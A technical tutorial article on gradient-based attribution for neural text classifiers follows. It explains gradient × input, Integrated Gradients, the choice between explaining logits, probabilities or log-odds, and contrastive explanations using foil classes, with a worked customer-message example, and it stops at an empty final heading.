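# Removing unwanted signals from gradient-based attributions in neural text classifiers

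## What gradient attributions measure and which signals are unwanted

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from their many parameters why they made a particular decision. Attribution methods partly explain a single decision by giving each word or token a score, called its attribution, for its contribution to a chosen output of the classifier. Gradient-based methods compute this score from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly.

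A word's gradient attribution score often mixes several signals. A word can score highly because it supports the class in question, but also because it supports every class, because it names a product that happened to attract complaints, or because the gradient is erratic near that text. Signal removal aims to keep the evidence the user asked about and discard the rest.

### From text to logits

The classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each token. An encoder combines the embeddings into a representation of the whole text. A final layer turns this representation into one raw score per class, called a logit. The logit for class $c$ and text $x$ is written $f_c(x)$. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up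 to one.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, wrote out a small classifier of this kind in full. Each embedding $e_t$ is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The encoder is a single layer of attention, the core operation of transformer networks. It gives each token a positive weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to one, and outputs the weighted average $\bar v$ of "value" vectors $v_t = W_v e_t$. The last layer multiplies this average by learned weights $W_\ell$.

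The gradient at token $t$, written $\nabla_{e_t} f_c(x)$, is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding. Each entry states how fast the logit changes as that coordinate changes. For the small classifier, with one attention head and a single output $f$, Lopardo and colleagues derived

$$\nabla_{e_t} f(x) = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell (v_t - \bar v)\, W_k^\top q .$$

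The first term is the effect of the token's own content on the output. The second is the effect of shifting attention, since changing the embedding also changes how much weight the token takes from its neighbours. Here $W_k$ and $q$ are the learned matrix and query vector that determine the attention weights, and $d$ is the dimension of $q$. Both terms grow with $\alpha_t$, but their signs depend on the other weights, so a token that receives much attention can still lower the score. The formula is longer for deeper encoders, but software can compute their gradients in the same way, with one backward pass.

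### Three ways to turn a gradient into a score

A user needs one number per token, not a vector. The simplest reduction is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector:

$$\lVert \nabla_{e_t} f_c(x) \rVert_2 .$$

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the logit is to a token. It is never negative, so it cannot separate words that support a class from words that oppose it. In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method they compared marked the word "questionable" as important, but among the gradient-based scores only gradient × input showed that it counted against the positive class.

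Gradient × input is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f_c(x) .$$

Gradient-times-input estimates how far the logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the embedding shrinks. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) used it in place of deleting each word in turn and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. Deletion takes one run of the model per word, whereas the gradient takes a single forward and backward pass. In the paper's experiments, both methods selected the same words for removal.

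The assumption of a constant gradient can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is zero too, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one and multiplies by the difference between them:

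$$(e_t - e'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} f_c\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)\, da .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct total of 1. Integrated Gradients divides the change in the logit from baseline to text among the tokens, and the scores add up to exactly that change, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, and they advise users to check that the total approximately matches the change in the logit. Gradient × input is the one-step version of Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and it is complete only for linear models.

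Choosing a baseline is awkward for text because a sequence of all-zero embeddings corresponds to no possible sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero baseline by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a word with no importance. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined a text's label, so they knew which tokens a good attribution should rank highest. With BERT, a widely used transformer encoder, and a single token planted in IMDB film reviews, Integrated Gradients ranked the planted token first in 59% of cases with the zero baseline and in 99% with a baseline built from BERT's mask token.

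The same experiments do not show that the most elaborate score is the best. On BERT, the plain gradient norm recovered at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine settings, while gradient × input recovered between 29% and 59%. On an LSTM, an older type of network that processes tokens in sequence, gradient × input found every plant that consisted of one token, while the norm recovered only about half the planted tokens in six of the nine settings. Bastings and colleagues also show one review in which the gradient norm scores the name "eastwood" highest, gradient × input scores it lowest, and Integrated Gradients scores it near the middle.

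Disagreement of this kind can arise even when the software is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as input features but only one prediction to explain, so infinitely many solutions exist without further conditions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method rests on assumptions and that a study should report them.

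Linearity, one of the usual conditions, explains why attributions mix signals. If a logit is the sum of two functions, one that responds to the wording of a complaint and one that responds to a brand name, then gradient × input and Integrated Gradients (with the baseline held fixed) return the sum of the two functions' attributions. The user sees only the total for each token, not the two parts. The gradient norm does not preserve this sum, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel before the norm is taken.

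### Four kinds of unwanted signal

Evidence shared by several classes raises all of their logits. In "My order is late", the word "order" indicates that the writer has bought something, which makes a complaint more likely, but also a question or praise. Its attribution for the complaint logit can be large even if the word does not help tell the classes apart. This happens because an attribution explains a single number, a point Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) stress in their survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. If that number is one class's logit, the calculation leaves out the other classes.

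A confounder is a property, such as brand, topic or author, that is related to both the text and the outcome. Suppose a faulty batch of Acme kettles caused many complaints in the months the training messages come from. The word "Acme" then raises the complaint logit in "My Acme kettle arrived on Tuesday", although the sentence contains no complaint. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a classifier for predicting what type of answer a question calls for had learned to use the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Bastings and colleagues cite work on sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Unlike "Acme" or "charles", a rating does state the reviewer's verdict, but it would still be an unwanted signal for anyone studying how reviewers phrase their displeasure.

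A distractor is a part of the input that does not vary with the outcome but that the model must cancel out to isolate the part that does. Suppose "not" appears more often in complaints, but also in longer messages of any class. If the count of "not" is $s + \ell$, where $s$ depends on whether the message is a complaint and $\ell$ depends on its length, and the count of "the" is $4\ell$, then subtracting a quarter of the count of "the" from the count of "not" leaves $s$. A classifier that learns this subtraction gives "the" a negative weight. In "The parcel did not reach the shop", both instances of "the" then count against complaint, although "the" is no rarer in complaints than in other messages of the same length. The negative score correctly describes the classifier's calculation, but it does not mean that people use "the" less when they complain.

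Numerical noise is variation in the scores that carries no information about the evidence. Some of it is approximation error, as when Integrated Gradients takes too few steps. More of it comes from gradients that change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" "Advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. They scored each word by leaving it out, without using gradients, so differentiation cannot have caused the jump. They trace it to the curvature of the model. Some apparent noise in an attribution may therefore accurately reflect an unstable classifier, and smoothing it away can hide that instability.

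### Unwanted by whom

Whether any of these signals is unwanted depends on the explanation's goal and user. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask authors to state both for an explanation, and the same request applies to anyone who removes signals from one. A developer debugging the complaint classifier needs to see that it relies on "Acme", because that reliance is the fault to fix. A researcher studying which wording persuades customers wants the brand's contribution removed, because a famous name may sell a product regardless of how its description is worded.

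Filtering an attribution can hide words that a debugger would want to test. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the attribution-display software Learning Interpretability Tool, describes a classifier that labelled a review of an actress's performance as negative. Both the gradient norm and Integrated Gradients gave noticeable weight to "actress" and "her". The tutorial then changed these words to "actor" and "his". The prediction stayed the same and the scores hardly moved, which suggests that gender did not drive this decision. If a filter had removed the gendered words from the attribution, a debugger would have had no reason to run the test.

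### Changing the explanation or changing the model

An analyst can adjust the attributions after training without changing the classifier, for example by explaining a different output, subtracting one attribution from another or averaging several. The predictions stay the same, which Madsen and colleagues count among the advantages of explaining a model after the fact. However, the classifier still relies on unwanted evidence, such as the brand name, even if the new scores no longer show it.

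The alternative is to change the model itself during training, for instance by gradient flipping, which penalizes the encoder for representing the confounder. The attributions may then look better because the classifier is a different one. In an early example that used another technique, Feng and colleagues found that their models stayed confident on questions cut down to one or two meaningless words, so they trained the models further to be uncertain about such remnants. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the average length to which they could cut a question without changing the answer rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy moved only from 77.4 to 78.0. The longer remnants are easier for people to understand, but they come from the retrained model, so they are weak evidence about the original.

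SmoothGrad, a common remedy for noise, averages the gradients computed on many randomly perturbed copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey show that this average, if it keeps the signs, is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. The scores therefore describe a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction, even though the classifier is not retrained.

### A running example

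A linear classifier sorts customer messages into complaint, question and praise. It has no hidden layers and no constant term, and simply adds up a contribution from each word. For the message "Refund my order, thanks", in which "my" contributes nothing, the contributions are:

| Word | Complaint | Question | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| refund | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| thanks | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
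| Logit | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier predicts complaint. Because it is linear, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline both return exactly the numbers in the table. For the complaint logit, they rank "order" first with 2.0, followed by "refund" with 1.5 and "thanks" with 0.

Yet "order" favours no class. Removing it lowers every logit by 2.0, to 1.5, 1.0 and 0, so the softmax probabilities remain at about 55% for complaint, 33% for question and 12% for praise. Removing "refund" changes the logits to 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, which lowers the probability of complaint to about 19% and changes the prediction to praise. The attribution correctly explains how the complaint logit reached 3.5, but it ranks the wrong word first for explaining why the classifier chose complaint over the other two classes.

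## Choosing the output to explain, and why one gradient can mix several outcomes

The attribution for the complaint logit ranked "order" first in "Refund my order, thanks", but a user who wants to know why the classifier chose complaint could instead explain the probability of the class, the logarithm of that probability, or the loss, which is the error score that training tries to minimize. Classifiers built in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, usually end at the logits and leave out the softmax. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that users of attribution tools such as Captum therefore often explain the logit without noticing that the probability would give a different answer.

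### From the logit to the probability

Let $z_c$ stand for the logit $f_c(x)$, and let $\nabla$ denote the gradient at one token's embedding. Softmax gives class $t$ the probability

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} .$$

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s} .$$

The gradient of the first term is $\nabla z_t$. For the second term, the chain rule gives

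$$\nabla \log \sum_s e^{z_s} = \frac{\sum_s e^{z_s}\, \nabla z_s}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \sum_s p_s \nabla z_s ,$$

because each exponential divided by the sum of all of them is a probability. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_s p_s \nabla z_s .$$

Since $\nabla \log p_t$ also equals $\nabla p_t / p_t$, multiplying both sides by $p_t$ gives the gradient of the probability:

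$$\nabla p_t = p_t \Big( \nabla z_t - \sum_s p_s \nabla z_s \Big) .$$

The bracket compares class $t$ with the probability-weighted average of all classes. A word that raises every logit equally also raises the average by that amount, so its effect cancels. A word that raises the logit of $t$ by less than it raises the average lowers the probability of $t$, even if its logit attribution is positive.

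The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the class labelled in the training data. Its gradient is the log-probability gradient with the sign reversed, so a positive loss attribution marks a word that makes the labelled class less likely. The loss also needs a label. If an annotator had labelled the example message a question, the loss gradient would explain the question class, even though the classifier predicts complaint.

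In the running example, the probabilities are 0.547 for complaint, 0.331 for question and 0.122 for praise. "Refund" contributes 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0 to the three logits. The probability-weighted average of these contributions is 0.547 × 1.5 + 0.331 × 0.5 − 0.122 × 1.0 = 0.86, so the word's attribution for the log-probability of complaint is 1.5 − 0.86 = 0.64. "Order" contributes 2.0 to all three logits and scores 0. "Thanks" scores −0.29 because it adds nothing to the complaint logit but adds to the other two. Deleting it raises the probability of complaint from 55% to 69%, so the negative sign is correct.

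The sizes of these attributions are less reliable than their signs. The classifier's logits are linear, but softmax is not, so gradient × input for the log-probability is only a local estimate. Deleting "refund" lowers the log-probability by 1.08, while gradient × input estimates a drop of 0.64. Integrated Gradients also differs from gradient × input here, because the probabilities used to weight the average vary along the path from the baseline to the text.

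### Evidence that the choice matters

Wang and Wang compared logit and probability gradients on 50,000 photographs and nine image classifiers by nudging every pixel slightly in the direction each gradient indicated. Following the logit gradient raised the logit without a matching gain in probability or accuracy. Following the probability gradient raised probability and accuracy more. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) obtained the same pattern in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They did so after correcting the published equations for the nudge and learning from Wang and Wang that its true size was three times the one reported. The test is partly circular, because a small step along the probability gradient should raise the probability faster than a step of the same size in another direction.

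In a more convincing experiment, Wang and Wang took bird photographs for which the classifier gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that an explanation marked as evidence against that species. If the explanation was right, the species should have become less likely. Its average share of the top two classes' combined probability was 0.29 before blurring. It rose to 0.42 with explanations of the logit and fell to 0.14 with explanations of the probability. Eriksson and colleagues found 0.40 and 0.20, respectively, for the same comparison. Explanations of the logit had evidently marked some features that both species share as evidence against one of them.

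Both experiments used images, and the gap between logit and probability attributions may be smaller in other settings. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the two grow more alike as the number of classes increases, and that logits are better for locating the relevant part of an image. Yet the bird classifier showed a gap with 200 species. The number of classes with non-negligible probability probably matters more than the total, since the others hardly affect the average.

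### Why confident predictions have small gradients

The average in the formula includes class $t$ itself. Taking $t$ out of it gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t (1 - p_t) \Big( \nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s \Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t} .$$

The bracket now compares class $t$ only with the other classes, weighted by their relative probabilities. The factor in front peaks at 0.25 when $p_t$ is one half and approaches zero as $p_t$ approaches zero or one. The log-probability and the loss keep only the factor $1 - p_t$, so their gradients also approach zero as the classifier becomes certain of $t$.

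Suppose the example message also contained the word "broken", which adds 5.0 to the complaint logit and nothing to the other two. The probability of complaint rises to 99.4%. "Refund" has the same weights as before, but its attribution for the log-probability falls from 0.64 to 0.008. In one sense this small score is right, because deleting "refund" would now leave complaint at 97.1%. The score for "broken" is more clearly misleading. Its gradient × input for the probability is only 0.03, even though deleting it would return the probability to 55%. Integrated Gradients avoids most of this problem because its path starts from a baseline where the three classes are equally likely, and its scores must add up to the whole rise from 33.3% to 99.4%.

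This shrinkage is one reason researchers began explaining logits. According to Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, the inventors of early gradient explanations, which used probabilities, already recognized the problem, and later work switched to logits to avoid it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, also warn that when the true loss gradient is close to zero, random variation from training can easily dominate it.

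An output that keeps the comparison without the shrinkage is the log-odds of the class against all its rivals:

$$\log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = z_t - \log \sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s} .$$

Its gradient is the bracket in the previous formula, without the factor in front. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same substitution when tracing a language model's output to its training documents, because cross-entropy can suppress the signal from tokens the model predicts confidently. The table gives gradient × input for each output in the running example, always for the complaint class. The last column shows the score of "refund" once "broken" is in the message.

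| Explained output | order | refund | thanks | refund, with "broken" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.008 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.64 | −0.29 | 0.008 |
| Loss (label: complaint) | 0 | −0.64 | 0.29 | −0.008 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.40 | −0.63 | 1.40 |

Within a single text, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the words identically. That may be why preliminary tests on images in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) showed few noticeable differences between heatmaps for the probability and for its logarithm. The factor matters when an analyst averages attributions over many texts, for example to compile a lexicon of complaint words. Averages of probability attributions depend mostly on borderline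 messages, and clear complaints contribute almost nothing, even though they may contain the most typical wording.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Explaining a single logit has a more fundamental weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding the same function $g(x)$ to the logit of every class. The function can be anything, as long as it does not depend on the class. Softmax multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every possible input. The logit gradients, however, change to

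$$\nabla \tilde z_c = \nabla z_c + \nabla g ,$$

and since $g$ is arbitrary, its gradient can be arbitrary too.

In the running example, let $g$ be 3.0 for each occurrence of "thanks". The word now contributes 3.0 to complaint, 3.5 to question and 4.0 to praise. It overtakes "order" as the top word for the complaint logit, even though it still lowers the probability of complaint. The change doesn't affect the classifier's probabilities for any message.

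The cancellation is elementary algebra, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks it numerically. Across 1,000 random inputs and 100 altered versions of a ten-class output layer, the probabilities never differed by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes the alteration to VGG19, an image classifier. The heatmaps for the logits became strongly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image, while the heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

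The result proves that a classifier's predictions do not determine the attribution of a single logit, since two classifiers that make the same predictions on every text can give that logit entirely different attributions. Their losses are also equal, so the training data cannot be used to decide which is better.

It does not prove that ordinary training produces a misleading $g$. Nor does it make the attribution false as a description of the logit, since the altered network really does add 3.0 for "thanks". Someone studying the network's internal arithmetic may want to see that. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves ask why logit gradients so often look sensible if they could be anything. Their proposal is to read each logit as a measure of how typical the input is of the class, that is, as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density. On this reading the logit gradient splits into two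 parts:

$$\nabla z_t = \nabla \log p_t + \sum_s p_s \nabla z_s .$$

The first part explains the classification, and the second describes how much the word adds to the text's typicality, regardless of class. All of the 2.0 for "order" belongs to the second part, as does 0.86 of the 1.5 for "refund".

To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained image classifiers whose implied densities matched the real data better or worse. The gradients of the better-matched networks were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without reducing accuracy, even when the ordinary network was the one tested. A standard regularizer that keeps gradients small had a similar effect. These results support the density interpretation, but the experiments used small images, and the main method for improving the match reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid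 logit gradients altogether. This advice goes further than the shift result requires, because many combinations of logits are unaffected by the shift.

The immune quantities include the probabilities, their logarithms, the loss, the log-odds, and the difference between one logit and the logit of a chosen foil. More generally, a weighted sum of logits is immune if the weights add up to zero, because $g$ then cancels. Gradients, gradient × input, and Integrated Gradients are also immune when applied to any of these quantities.

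An output that is unaffected by a common shift can still be vulnerable to other manipulations. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a tiny, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. Unlike the common shift, the ripple slightly alters the loss. It works because a tiny function can still be steep, whichever output is explained, so no choice in the table above protects against it.

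### One encoder with two prediction heads

One gradient can also mix outcomes from different prediction heads, which some networks have as separate output layers on top of the same encoder. *Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style* (Pryzant, Sone and Basu, 2018) describes a network with two such heads for search advertisements. One head predicts whether an advertisement has a high or low click-through rate, and the other predicts its brand, a confounder. Each head has its own loss, $L_Y$ for clicks and $L_C$ for the brand.

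If the designer simply adds the losses, each token's embedding receives the sum of two gradients:

$$\nabla (L_Y + L_C) = \nabla L_Y + \nabla L_C .$$

Suppose gradient × input for "Acme" is −0.2 for the outcome loss and −1.4 for the brand loss, while for "leaking" it is −1.5 and −0.1. Both words total −1.6, so the total doesn't show that "leaking" mainly helps predict the outcome and "Acme" mainly helps predict the brand. If the two parts had opposite signs, they could cancel and make an important word seem irrelevant. Pryzant and colleagues reversed the sign of the brand head's gradient during training, which turns the sum into a difference but still doesn't separate the two parts.

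Pryzant and colleagues concluded that gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients do not apply directly to their network, because its gradients are "a composite of signals". This is true of the total loss and of the gradients that train the encoder, but it is too broad for explanations of the trained network. An analyst can then ignore the brand head and differentiate one logit of the outcome head, which gives a gradient with a single source. The first attribution method they propose already uses such gradients. It multiplies the encoder's activations by the outcome head's weights, and because that head is linear, its weights are the gradient of its logits with respect to the encoder's output.

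Shared parts of the encoder are still ambiguous. In the one-layer attention classifier of the previous section, both heads would take as input the same weighted average $\bar v$, formed with the same attention weights $\alpha_t$. The weight on "Acme" may be high only because the brand head uses the word. An analyst who treats attention weights as an explanation of the outcome would then wrongly attribute the outcome to "Acme". The gradient norm has part of the same problem, because the first term of the gradient, $\alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top$, differs between tokens only in $\alpha_t$. Gradient × input turns this term into $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, which is small if the outcome head, with weights $W_\ell$, makes little use of the content of "Acme".

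Picking the right head does not remove the confounder. If brand helps to predict clicks, the outcome head can use the brand information in the shared features, and the gradient of its logit will correctly attribute importance to the brand name. Separating the two outputs shows what each head responds to, but the outcome head's attributions still mix brand with other evidence.

### Influence without direction

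Even an explanation restricted to one outcome may not show which class a word supports. The gradient norm has this defect, as the earlier example of "questionable" showed, and so do attention weights, because they are never negative. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked whether the sign of an explanation matched the direction in which a feature moved the prediction. Most of the methods they tested often failed, especially raw attention, which could give a high weight to a feature that suppressed the predicted class.

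*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) separates a token's value from its importance in a simplified model of a binary classifier. The value is the token's signed contribution to the log-odds, and the importance determines its weight relative to the other tokens. The log-odds are the weighted average of the values. If a text consists of one token with value 2, the log-odds are 2. Adding a second token with the same importance but value 0 halves the log-odds to 1. The new token influences the prediction, although on its own it favours neither class.

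The same gap appears when researchers judge whole lists of words. Pryzant and colleagues start from a coefficient $I(L)$, which measures how much better one can predict the outcome by knowing which words of lexicon $L$ a text contains, beyond what the confounders already reveal. A word found mostly in successful advertisements and a word found mostly in failures can both improve the prediction, so a high $I(L)$ does not say which outcome the lexicon belongs to. They therefore multiply it by a measure of direction:

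$$I'(L, x) = I(L) \cdot \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{v \in L} \log \frac{p_{xv}}{1 - p_{xv}} ,$$

where $p_{xv}$ is the proportion of texts containing word $v$ that have outcome $x$. If 80 of 100 advertisements with a certain word succeeded, its log-odds are 1.39 for success and −1.39 for failure.

The proportions used in this repair are raw counts, not adjusted for brand, so the confounder can still affect the direction even though $I(L)$ controls for it. Zero is also the right dividing point only when the classes are balanced, as in the study's matched pairs of successful and unsuccessful advertisements. If 10% of all messages were praise, a word whose messages were praise 30% of the time would be a strong sign of praise, but its log-odds would be −0.85.

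The sign of a logit's gradient shows whether a small change to the input would raise or lower that logit, but not whether the change would favour that class over the others. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) note in *A matter of attitude* that a change which raises the score of the correct class may raise the score of a wrong class even more. In their image experiments, keeping the sign clearly helped. On one network, they blacked out pixels in order of importance and measured how often the original prediction survived, averaged over the whole deletion. This figure fell from 0.23 with absolute gradients to 0.11 with only positive gradients, so the signed map was better at ranking the pixels that mattered first. Also requiring the gradient to be larger than that of every other class did not improve the result further on that network and made it slightly worse on several others. Keeping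 the sign therefore mattered more than comparing classes in these tests, although blacking out a pixel is a cruder change than the small ones that gradients describe.

### Which output to choose

If a binary classifier has one logit and a sigmoid, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the logit can be explained directly because it already equals the log-odds of one class against the other. Reversing its sign gives the log-odds for the other class. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends this logit over the probability for a related family of attribution methods, because contributions to a probability do not simply add up. If the classifier has two logits and a softmax, the equivalent output is their difference, $z_1 - z_2$, since either logit alone can include a shift common to both.

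With three or more classes, the log-odds of the chosen class against all others are a good output for explaining why the classifier chose it, even when the classifier is confident. A user interested in one specific alternative can instead explain the difference between the two classes' logits. The probability is a better choice for a user who needs to know how much a word changed it, preferably with Integrated Gradients so that confident predictions do not hide the effect. A single logit is suitable only when the user also wants to see evidence that the class shares with others.

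In a multi-label classifier, a text can have several labels at once, each with its own logit and sigmoid. The probabilities are not normalized across labels, so adding the same function to every logit would change them, and the shift result does not apply. Each logit is the log-odds that its label is present, and the analyst should explain the labels one at a time. If "refund" supports both "complaint" and "billing", it belongs in both explanations, and subtracting one label's attribution from the other's would remove valid evidence. Summing the logits before differentiating would produce another composite gradient.

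## Removing evidence shared with other classes

Contrastive methods remove shared evidence, such as the word "order" in the running example, by comparing the explained class with another class, called the foil. The contrastive gradient is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits. From it, the user learns why the classifier preferred complaint to praise, for example, and not just why complaint scored highly.

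### Subtracting one foil

The analyst first chooses the explained class $t$ and the foil $s$. One backward pass from the difference between their logits gives the contrastive gradient at each token embedding $e_i$:

$$g_i = \nabla_{e_i}(z_t - z_s) = \nabla_{e_i} z_t - \nabla_{e_i} z_s .$$

Gradient × input or Integrated Gradients then turns the contrastive gradient into token scores. The last step is to check that the scores add up to the change in $z_t - z_s$ between baseline and text. This should hold approximately for Integrated Gradients, but for gradient × input only if the classifier is linear, as it is in the running example:

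| Word | Complaint alone | Complaint against question | Complaint against praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| refund | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| thanks | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both contrastive totals match the differences between the logits, 3.5 − 3.0 and 3.5 − 2.0. Each word's score is also its contribution to the log odds between the two classes. The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities and leaves $z_t - z_s = \log(p_t / p_s)$. The score of 1.0 for "refund" therefore means the word multiplies the odds of complaint over question by $e^{1.0}$, or about 2.7.

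For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, subtracting one class's attributions from another's gives the same result as attributing the difference between their scores, as long as both attributions use the same baseline. This does not work for the gradient norm, because norms are not additive, so the analyst must subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this subtraction to language models, which choose the next word from tens of thousands of candidates. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, in this case "from", which explains little more than the "-ing" ending. With "crying" as the foil, the explanation pointed to "dog", and with "walking" it pointed to "stop". Yin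 and Neubig also define a contrastive score without gradients, which compares the effects of erasing token $i$ on the two outputs:

$$\big(q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q_s(x) - q_s(x_{\neg i})\big) .$$

Here $q_t$ and $q_s$ are the model's outputs for the predicted word and the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the text with token $i$ zeroed out.

In tests on sentences where grammar determines the right word, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding words higher than ordinary scores did. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the deciding word is "teenagers", which rules out "herself". The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with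 gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Making erasure contrastive improved accuracy by a similar amount, from 63.1% to 64.6%, but the share of erasure explanations that participants called useful rose much more, from 47% to 65%. The gains may be smaller for a three-class classifier, since its logits have fewer kinds of evidence to mix.

### Choosing the foil

"Refund" scores 1.0 when complaint is contrasted with question and 2.5 when it is contrasted with praise. Both scores are correct, because the word supports complaint, slightly supports question and counts against praise. The second most likely class is a natural foil when the decision is close, but it is not necessarily the class the model would predict without the evidence. In the example, question is the second most likely class, but deleting "refund" changes the prediction to praise. The contrast with question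 cannot show this because it does not include the praise logit.

A very different class often makes an uninformative foil. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar et al., 2020) used Grad-CAM to explain why an image classifier with 1,000 classes recognized a bull mastiff. Grad-CAM multiplies each of a network's internal feature maps by the average gradient over that map and adds up the results. For most of the 999 possible foils, the explanation highlighted the same region, the dog's face, which distinguishes a bull mastiff equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. Only similar classes gave a more specific explanation. When the foil was a boxer, another breed of dog, the explanation highlighted the snout.

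Instead of subtracting logits, Prabhushankar and colleagues differentiate the cross-entropy loss with the foil as the label. The formulas from the previous section show why this also gives a contrast:

$$\nabla(-\log p_s) = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_s) .$$

If the classifier gives class $t$ a probability close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_s$. Unlike the loss for the predicted class, this loss still has a usable gradient in this case.

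The best foil for understanding a wrong prediction is the correct class. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* for errors in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Eriksson and colleagues add that the comparison remains useful even when the classifier strongly favoured the wrong class over all others.

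Jacovi and colleagues also reversed the procedure by fixing the words and searching for the foil against which they mattered most. Their classifier assigned biographies to 27 professions. For each foil, they divided the predicted profession's probability by the sum of its probability and the foil's, then measured how much this share changed when they masked names and pronouns. For biographies classified as paralegal, the share fell by 10.5 percentage points against attorney, 1.2 against accountant and 0.02 against composer. Only 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. The classifier evidently used gender to tell these two similar jobs apart, and an analyst who had chosen composer as the foil would have missed this.

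### Weighing all the other classes

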